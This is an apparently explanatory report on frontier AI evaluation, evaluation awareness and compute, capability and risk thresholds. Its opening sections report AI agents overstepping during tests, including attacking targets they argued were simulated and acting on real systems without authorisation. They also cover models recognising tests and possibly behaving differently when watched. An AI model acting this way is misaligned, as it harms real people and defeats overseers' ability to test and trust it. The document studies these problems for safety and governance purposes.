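Several of these incidents followed impossible or misconfigured tasks. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task pushes a model towards more extreme solutions, although Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as a condition for a fair score.

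The incidents also made Anthropic less certain, so its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

### Evaluation awareness

AISI could not determine to what extent the agents in its incident understood that their targets were real. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves. This is most troublesome in propensity tests, where evaluators want to know whether a model will misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking.

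In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published on 2 December. This figure does not show that the model always concluded it was in a test, or that it then acted differently. The rate in real use matters just as much, because a model that considered this just as often in its ordinary work would be poor at telling tests from real use and could not easily behave well only in tests.

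Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic estimates that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how the behaviour changed, in direction or size. This omission is serious because the 43% figure is a minor concern if awareness led the model to word an answer more carefully, but if it led the model to drop a harmful plan, the audit is weak evidence of how the model will treat customers.

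Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests might look harmless during an evaluation but behave differently after release.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that persuades itself that real people are simulated is also dangerous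 outside a test.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, at least in part, while one that depends on recognising the test may disappear once the model is released.

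### How far the remedies help

Outside replication guards against one team's mistakes. When AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, each could check the other's work. But replication does little about mistakes that every team makes, such as using too small a computing budget, and it usually requires the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 but ran few tests of its own, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This kind of assessment can catch wrong conclusions drawn from the developer's data, but is much less likely to catch errors in the data.

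More realistic tests would narrow the evaluation gap and give models fewer clues that they are being tested, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Realism can also be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access in July because a human attacker would have it, and now requires its evaluators to justify such access each time. AISI (2026) has since stated that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A convincing imitation of the internet would be safer, but it would take a lot of work to build, and a capable model may notice the difference.

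Deeper access for evaluators is the most promising answer to sandbagging and evaluation awareness, because neither is reliably visible in a model's answers. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. They could then suppress the model's awareness of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, a measurement that cheema found missing. Evaluators usually get much less access. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Even AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and had to leave both out of part of its cheating study. Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The observations that METR published on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 were from 23 September and concerned an earlier version of the model.

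The Hugging Face investigation shows what better access can achieve. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a contractor to its offices for two days. When they reported gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more, eventually about 1,300 records with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI still decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason for this concern.

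A safety margin means acting as if the model were more capable than the tests showed. It is the only one of these remedies that helps against a method nobody has thought of yet. After 12 failures in 12 runs, for instance, a cautious developer would plan for a success rate of at least 22% instead of zero. Choosing the size of the margin is hard. In AISI's study of computing budgets, the best models could reliably complete tasks about seven times as long with the larger budget, so a developer who had tested with the smaller one and allowed for a doubling would still have greatly underestimated them. Margins also have drawbacks. Anthropic chose a wider one for the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, the general-use version of its model, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

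Monitoring after release can catch behaviour that no test anticipated, but only after it has happened, and it can also miss incidents. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases of models reaching real systems, it found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered in August while collecting records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. AISI contained its own incident within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents' unauthorised activity had been going on for three days. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said detection after the fact would not be enough.

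METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to allow independent investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs would give evaluators real failures to build tests from, and would show how often an approved model later did something its tests had missed. They would be less useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see most of what people do with the copies.

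## Three kinds of threshold: compute, capability and risk

Once evaluators have a result and have allowed for its errors, someone has to compare it with a limit. Developers and lawmakers set three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is a number of operations used to train a model, a capability threshold is a level of ability, and a risk threshold is a probability of harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and what it can do as a rough guide to the risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to harm.

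### What each kind measures

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are those it reads in training. An invented model with 100 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether the model will cross a compute threshold. An auditor can later compare the total with the number of chips and the hours they ran. But better data or a better training method can make the model much more capable without changing the count.

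A model crosses a capability threshold when

success rate at a stated task, with the best available method ≥ *k*

Developers usually describe the task and the level *k* in words. Evaluators can check this kind of threshold only once they have a model to test, either finished or saved partway through training. Even a perfect measurement would leave out the number of attackers, their access to the model and their victims' defences. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

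A risk threshold can take two forms. The absolute form limits the total probability of harm:

P(harm of at least severity *S* within a year) < *p*

The marginal form limits how much the model adds:

P(harm of at least *S*, with the model) − P(harm of at least *S*, without it) ≤ *d*

Suppose the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing at least $10 billion is 2% without a new model and 2.3% with it. An absolute limit of 1% would block this model and every other, because the risk is already over the limit. A marginal limit of half a percentage point would allow the model, because it adds only 0.3 points. But if ten developers each release a model that adds 0.4 points, all ten pass, and the yearly chance rises from 2% to 6%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Checking the total risk against an absolute limit would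 reveal it, but would not settle which of the ten developers should have held back.

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal form where AI worsens an existing danger. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger that would not exist without advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is zero and the two forms are equivalent.

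Both forms also need a scope. A limit on harm within one year leaves out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be lower, since it covers a smaller part of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, which once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast of 30 in a million each. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged.

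A developer can in principle check a risk threshold at any time, even before training, but this requires estimating the risk, and nobody has all the information needed. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

### An argument for using both risk and capability

Koessler and colleagues want developers to write down risk thresholds but, for now, to make most decisions with capability thresholds. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

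1. A model is unacceptable because of the harm it may do to people, so the most principled limit is one on the likelihood and severity of harm.
2. A limit on anything else may allow more risk than anyone intended. For example, a company could unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from its model's hacking ability as from its knowledge of biology, because it never expressed the two in the same unit.
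3. Estimates of the risk from frontier AI are very unreliable, partly because there have been few incidents to learn from. Evaluators can assess capabilities more reliably.
4. An unreliable number should not decide by itself whether a developer releases a model.
5. Developers should therefore set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide.

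They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improve. Until then, exceeding one could have a milder consequence, such as a duty to inform the board or run more tests.

They also expect that setting a limit in advance will make it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But they admit that a fixed limit gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could respond by checking the estimates themselves or requiring outside assessors.

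The last step of the argument is weak. Choosing a capability threshold that keeps risk below a limit requires estimating how much risk each level of capability brings, but the argument's premise is that such estimates are unreliable. The developer does at least make the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, and outsiders have time to dispute it, which makes it harder to manipulate but no more accurate.

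The claim that risk estimates are less reliable than capability tests has held up since 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that the field still had no consensus on the best methods. The methods used for nuclear plants assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. Capability tests are also flawed, because models now cheat on them and recognise when they are being tested. But risk estimates usually take test results as an input, so they contain the tests' errors as well as their own.

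### What experts thought of each kind

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 166 experts to 98 statements about thresholds. The OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere ran the survey in September and October 2024. Scores range from −2 (everyone strongly disagreed) to 2 (everyone strongly agreed).

| Kind of threshold | Should exist | A use that experts supported | Score for that use |
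|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.13 | deciding when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Risk | 1.07 | informing the decision to release | 1.22 |
| Red line | 1.01 | deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system | 1.07 |
| Compute | 0.28 | picking out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |

The experts gave only mild support (0.56) to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the central step in Koessler and colleagues' proposal. They were exactly neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. They agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and disagreed almost as strongly that companies should set them alone (−1.43).

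Respondents disagreed most about compute thresholds. People from the private sector slightly opposed using these thresholds even to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). The private-sector score comes from only about 25 people. Companies that would face the scrutiny have a reason to oppose it, but some of their staff may also know better than outsiders how loosely compute tracks capability.

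The survey is not independent support for Koessler and colleagues, because Jonas Schuett worked on both and the survey used their categories. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to participants that thresholds were.

### Compute thresholds and the Claude models of 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026, makes both figures look less secure. It reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and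 in many cases "considerably less" (Kaplan, 2026).

The AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, which under its recitals includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) or other material modification by the developer. Anthropic's figure includes this later training too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so omitted training is not the explanation. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

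Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because the law applies to any developer that has trained at least one frontier model. But Anthropic's other models would not count as frontier models, however capable they were.

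Fixed lines also lose force as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 made each operation worth about three of the old ones. If improvements of that size came every year, then after *t* years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with

10²⁶ / 3^*t*

operations. This falls to 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so the whole difference between the Californian and European lines would be worth about two years of progress. At the same time, developers keep running larger training runs, which push more models over each line. A fixed compute threshold can therefore catch more models every year and still miss more of the dangerous ones.

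Reinforcement learning makes the count of operations harder to interpret, even though both laws include it in the total. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected that the loss misses whatever the later training adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149). Counting operations avoids part of this problem because the total includes those used for reinforcement learning. But it treats an operation in pretraining as equal to one in reinforcement learning,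 and the two may add very different amounts of ability.

Neither law counts the computing a model does on users' tasks after release. Running a model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations. For the invented model with 100 billion parameters, a long hacking attempt of 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than two millionths of the operations used to train it. A compute threshold therefore misses differences in the computing used on a task, which AISI's cyber tests showed can decide whether an attack succeeds.

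Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this, because they want the threshold only as a first filter. In Koessler and colleagues' scheme, a model that crosses the threshold gets closer scrutiny and some precautions, and the results of that scrutiny determine what happens next. Compute is also the only measure available before a model exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also says compute is best used as an initial filter, but warns that it may miss small dangerous models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones.

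A crude filter such as a compute threshold is acceptable if its mistakes do little harm. A harmless model above the threshold undergoes some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below it may get no outside scrutiny at all, which is a reason to set the threshold low. One respondent to the public consultation that accompanied the OECD survey warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure". After Kaplan's disclosure, 10²⁵ still looks like a usable filter for the leading models, but 10²⁶ does not.

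backslashN raises a more serious worry, about proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a developer can train a frontier model with less computing power than the negotiators assumed, it may be able to do so in a cluster that nobody is watching. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, which may be more than the typical Claude model used.

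### When careful evaluators disagree

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds. Their weakness is that evaluators can interpret the wording differently. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can "meaningfully assist" novices in making a biological weapon, and two evaluators apply this to Active Site's laboratory trial. One looks at how many people finished all three core tasks, finds slightly fewer among those with AI, and concludes that the models are below the threshold. The other looks at growing cells, where more people succeeded with AI, and concludes that the models did help novices with a necessary step. Both read the data correctly, but they disagree about whether a model has to help people complete all the tasks or only make more progress.

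Developers may also disagree about what to compare a model with. Suppose novices solve 5% of a set of problems with the internet as it was in 2023, 15% with the AI models that anyone can now use, and 17% with the new model. The new model adds 12 percentage points to the 2023 baseline but only 2 to what people can already do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure the danger of a model without safeguards, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. The same model with the same scores could therefore be over one company's threshold and under another's.

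The same thing can happen with a threshold for attacks on "many hardened systems", which is close to part of OpenAI's "Critical" level. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 completed runs. One evaluator may reason that experts spent months securing this network and left no deliberate way in, so a model that always defeats it can probably defeat many others. Another may object that twelve successes against one network are evidence about only that network, that a configuration mistake gave the model a head start, and that an unmonitored system isn't hardened. The objection about sample size is correct, since more runs on the same network would provide little evidence about others. Still, the first evaluator could reasonably act without waiting for more networks, because they take so long to build.

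More exact wording would settle such disputes. For example, a developer could define the threshold as success in at least half of attempts against eight of ten unfamiliar networks, each with a security team on duty. Two evaluators would then almost always agree, but the numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers could tune a model to stay just below them. The OECD survey's participants took this danger seriously (1.20) and supported numerical thresholds only moderately (0.62). A developer could use the exact rule as an automatic trigger and keep the general wording alongside it, so that a plainly dangerous model is not cleared just because it defeated only seven networks.

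### Early-warning levels and safety margins

A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold may have no time left to build the safeguards. An early-warning level is a lower level of ability at which the developer starts to prepare, for instance by testing more often or by adding protections. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one for chemical and biological risks in 2025. Where ability has a numerical scale, a developer can build a safety margin into the warning level:

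warning level = threshold / (*g* × *e*)

Here *g* is the factor by which ability may grow before the developer has tested again and finished the safeguards, and *e* is the factor by which the tests may understate ability.

Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take an expert 30 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and the next test and the safeguards together take four months, then *g* is 2. If the tests may understate ability by a factor of three, *e* is 3 and the warning level is 30 / (2 × 3), or 5 hours. With *e* at 7, roughly the gap that AISI found between small and large computing budgets, the warning level falls to about 2 hours. A level that low will cause more false alarms, and a developer that gets used to them may stop taking them seriously.

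The formula assumes that ability grows gradually. On AISI's hardest network, however, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two Astra models tested there, succeeded in all 11 completed runs. A warning level set at a 20% success rate, for example, would have given no warning. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording how many steps a model completes, as AISI does on its easier network. A model that regularly completes 25 of 32 steps deserves attention even if it has never finished.

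### The limit after the safeguards

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe enough to release with protections, so developers need another limit for that decision. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, an enabling-capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without additional safeguards, and an acceptable development or deployment threshold determines whether the developer may continue training or release the model with those safeguards in place. In the example of the novice attacking a company, the model crosses the first threshold when it can guide the novice through the break-in. Whether the developer may then release it depends on how often the filters and account checks would stop such a person.

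The answer for the same model can depend on how it is released. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether it planned to keep a model closed, offer it to a limited group or publish its weights. The form of release matters because filters on a company's own servers don't affect copies that people run elsewhere.

The acceptable-deployment threshold is in effect a limit on residual risk, although developers rarely put a number on it. In the frameworks the Forum reviewed in 2025, OpenAI assessed whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A developer may choose capability thresholds because risk is hard to estimate, but it still has to judge the risk before release. This supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to write the limit down beforehand, even as a rough figure.

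### Red lines

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a threshold based on capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of any safeguards, but note that the term has no universally accepted definition. People also apply the term to bans on particular uses of AI. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain dangers outright instead of trying to manage them.

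The best-known list for AI comes from a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists. In summary, the scientists proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
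- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

This list mixes what a system does with what it is able to do. A ban on seeking power allows a system that could seek power but never does, and people can enforce it by monitoring the system's behavior. Enforcing a ban on the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks requires tests before release, and no number of failed attempts to elicit an ability can fully prove that a model lacks it. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave as much room for disagreement as the wording of companies' thresholds.

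Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is acceptable could depend on the choice between a red line and a capability threshold. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk and released it with safeguards. Under the proposed red line, no safeguard would make the model acceptable if it could do to a real company what it did to AISI's simulated one. Companies' security staff would then lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. A red line is easier to justify for help with designing biological weapons, where legitimate uses are few and the harm could be irreversible.

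The experts in the OECD survey wanted a firmer response to red lines than to capability thresholds. They strongly agreed (1.27) that a company whose model crosses a red line should pause development and deployment until the model is back below it. For capability thresholds, they supported a pause less strongly (0.83), and only if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

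## How the acceptable level of risk is chosen

Some industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these limits with AI developers' capability thresholds, which serve as proxies for risk but don't specify the likelihood of harm.

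The two British figures are enough to decide only the extreme cases. For risks between them, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle known as ALARP. For example, a plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 may run, but if a new valve would halve that risk at modest cost, the operator has to fit it.

Limits of this kind apply to each plant or each hour of flight, so the total risk grows with the activity. According to the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the American nuclear regulator's benchmark is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that only just met this benchmark would together have about a 1% chance of core damage each year. A limit on each AI model would likewise let the total risk grow as developers release more models.

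### What makes such numbers possible

Engineers check a limit of one in a billion per flight hour by calculating the risk from the aircraft's parts. Checking it by observing one aircraft would take about 114,000 years of nonstop flight. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three independent control systems fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of a crash is then (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. This is a simple fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The result depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If a fault in a shared power supply can disable all three, and its chance is 1 in a million per hour, the real risk is about 1,000 times the limit.

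This calculation requires failure rates for the parts, a nearly complete list of the ways the parts can fail together, and a design that stays the same long enough for the numbers to remain accurate. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics disputed its probabilities, but the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with events of this kind.

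Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its developer may replace it within months. There is no good equivalent of the flight-hour, because an hour of use could be spent proofreading or searching for software flaws. Unlike mechanical failures, attackers also change their methods when they meet a safeguard.

AISI and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began to discuss thresholds. This fairly answers the complaint that AI has too little history, although reactor engineers could at least test pumps and valves separately. The nuclear example supports estimating AI risks now more than it supports enforcing a limit based on the estimates, because the most useful result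 of the 1975 study was its ranking of causes.

### A limit worked through

An example with invented figures shows what a numerical limit would demand of a capability test. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most one successful biological attack per 1,000 years, and that people make 10 attempts a year. Then

attempts per year × rise in the chance of success ≤ extra successes allowed per year

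10 × rise ≤ 1/1,000, so rise ≤ 1/10,000

The model may therefore raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 0.01 percentage points.

No practical uplift trial could detect so small a rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ the rate with it. If 1 in 10,000 people succeed without the model and 2 in 10,000 with it, each group needs about 235,000 people. With the 6.6% base rate from Active Site's laboratory trial, each group needs about 97 million, more than the population of Britain.

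The easiest case to test is a task that nobody can do without the model, because researchers then only have to watch for a single success. Even then, they could rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence only if about 30,000 people tried the task with the model and all failed. At Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, that trial would cost about $370 million.

The number of attempts is also largely unknown, since many failed attempts may never come to light. With the same limit of one extra success per 1,000 years, the permitted rise depends on it as follows:

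| Attempts per year | Largest permitted rise per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (one per decade) | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Two experts who agree about the model and the limit could thus differ by a factor of 10,000 over how much uplift to allow. New attackers drawn in by the model count against the same allowance. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, ten extra attempts a year would use it up.

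*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to identify "substantial" increases in risk, which it defines as anything greater than detectable. Evaluators can apply this definition, but it makes the limit depend on the size of the experiment. By the formula above, a trial as large as Active Site's could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% only if it reached about 22%. That rise is roughly 1,500 times what the invented limit allows. A trial can therefore show that a model is far over such a limit, but it can't show that a model is under it.

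### Estimating what trials cannot measure

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticised AI companies' early policies for having neither a well-defined risk tolerance nor even a semi-quantitative estimate of the risk. Researchers have since tried to make such estimates by breaking a harm into steps, as Murray and colleagues did to calculate the damage from cyberattacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building a risk model. Modellers estimate how frequent, successful and harmful attacks are, first without AI and then with it, using benchmark scores and other indicators as evidence. Researchers have built nine models of cyber risk this way. Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example in which a moderately well-resourced group uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small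 companies. AI reduces the time and skill the group needs, so its attacks become more frequent and more successful.

A trial can be smaller if it measures AI's effect on each step of an attack instead of on the whole attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each one. The whole attack then succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If AI raises the chance to 12% at every step, the attack succeeds about 2 times in 10,000, slightly over the limit in the worked example. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 people per group, which is still a huge trial but 60 times smaller than one that tests the whole attack at once. However, the modeller has to assume that the list of steps is right and that a person's chance of passing a step doesn't depend on whether they passed the previous one.

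Where there are no data, modellers ask experts. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range for a quantity such as the number of attackers. A computer then draws values from the ranges thousands of times, multiplies them and reports the spread of results. If four independent estimates are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the experts err in the same direction on all four, the product can be wrong by a factor of 81.

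Experts sometimes make the same mistake, as when they overestimated how much models would help novices in Active Site's trial. That forecast could be checked within months. Modellers can rarely check their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, though for common crimes they can compare their results with reported losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts ten times the usual damage when losses have not visibly changed, which would be a reason to review the model.

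*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which can combine expert opinion with test results. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities influence which others. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that influence it. The paper's worked example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get passwords or money. According to the paper, AI can make the messages more realistic, tailor them to the victim, automate the websites and accounts behind them, and increase their number, but it can also help defenders detect them.

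A small part of such a network, with invented figures, shows how it works. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can write convincing personalised messages. If it can, 5% of the people who receive one will give up their password, and if it cannot, 1% will. The expected rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and others pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to

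(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

and the expected rate rises to about 3.6%. A developer with a limit of 3% would now have to act, and a critic could see exactly which figure to dispute.

The tables are the main difficulty. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 probabilities, and few experts could reliably give even a handful of them. The phishing paper also doesn't name an acceptable level of risk, and most of the company thresholds it reviews have no numbers. One exception comes from Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, which sets a threshold at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But such a fall could lead to a few more attacks or to thousands, depending on how many people the current cost deters.

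Ziosi and colleagues also worry about false precision. They mention an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making, which compares options across many plausible futures instead of relying on one best estimate. For instance, a developer could ask which safeguards would keep the harm tolerable whether there were one attempt a year or 1,000. This suits a problem where the number of attempts is the least reliable estimate, but nobody has tested it much on frontier AI.

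### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers avoid some of these difficulties by estimating only how much risk a model adds to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this generally sensible because added risk is easier to measure than total risk. They are concerned about the choice of baseline, which may be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own last model or a competitor's model.

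Two current policies use baselines with fixed dates. For help to novices in creating known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls such baselines "pre-AI". A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a riskier one.

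A moving baseline makes risk creep worse, because each rise becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, that each new model raises the chance by a fifth compared with the best existing model, and that every developer accepts a rise of up to a quarter:

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over the best existing model | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
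|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 20% | 20% |
| 4th | 2.1% | 20% | 107% |
| 10th | 6.2% | 20% | 519% |

Every release passes the developers' test, and nobody has miscalculated or broken a promise. A rule that risk must not exceed twice its pre-AI level would have stopped the fourth release.

At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. Meta's framework set a particularly high bar, since a model met the "critical" threshold only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because an attacker could have used either one. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer.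 Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

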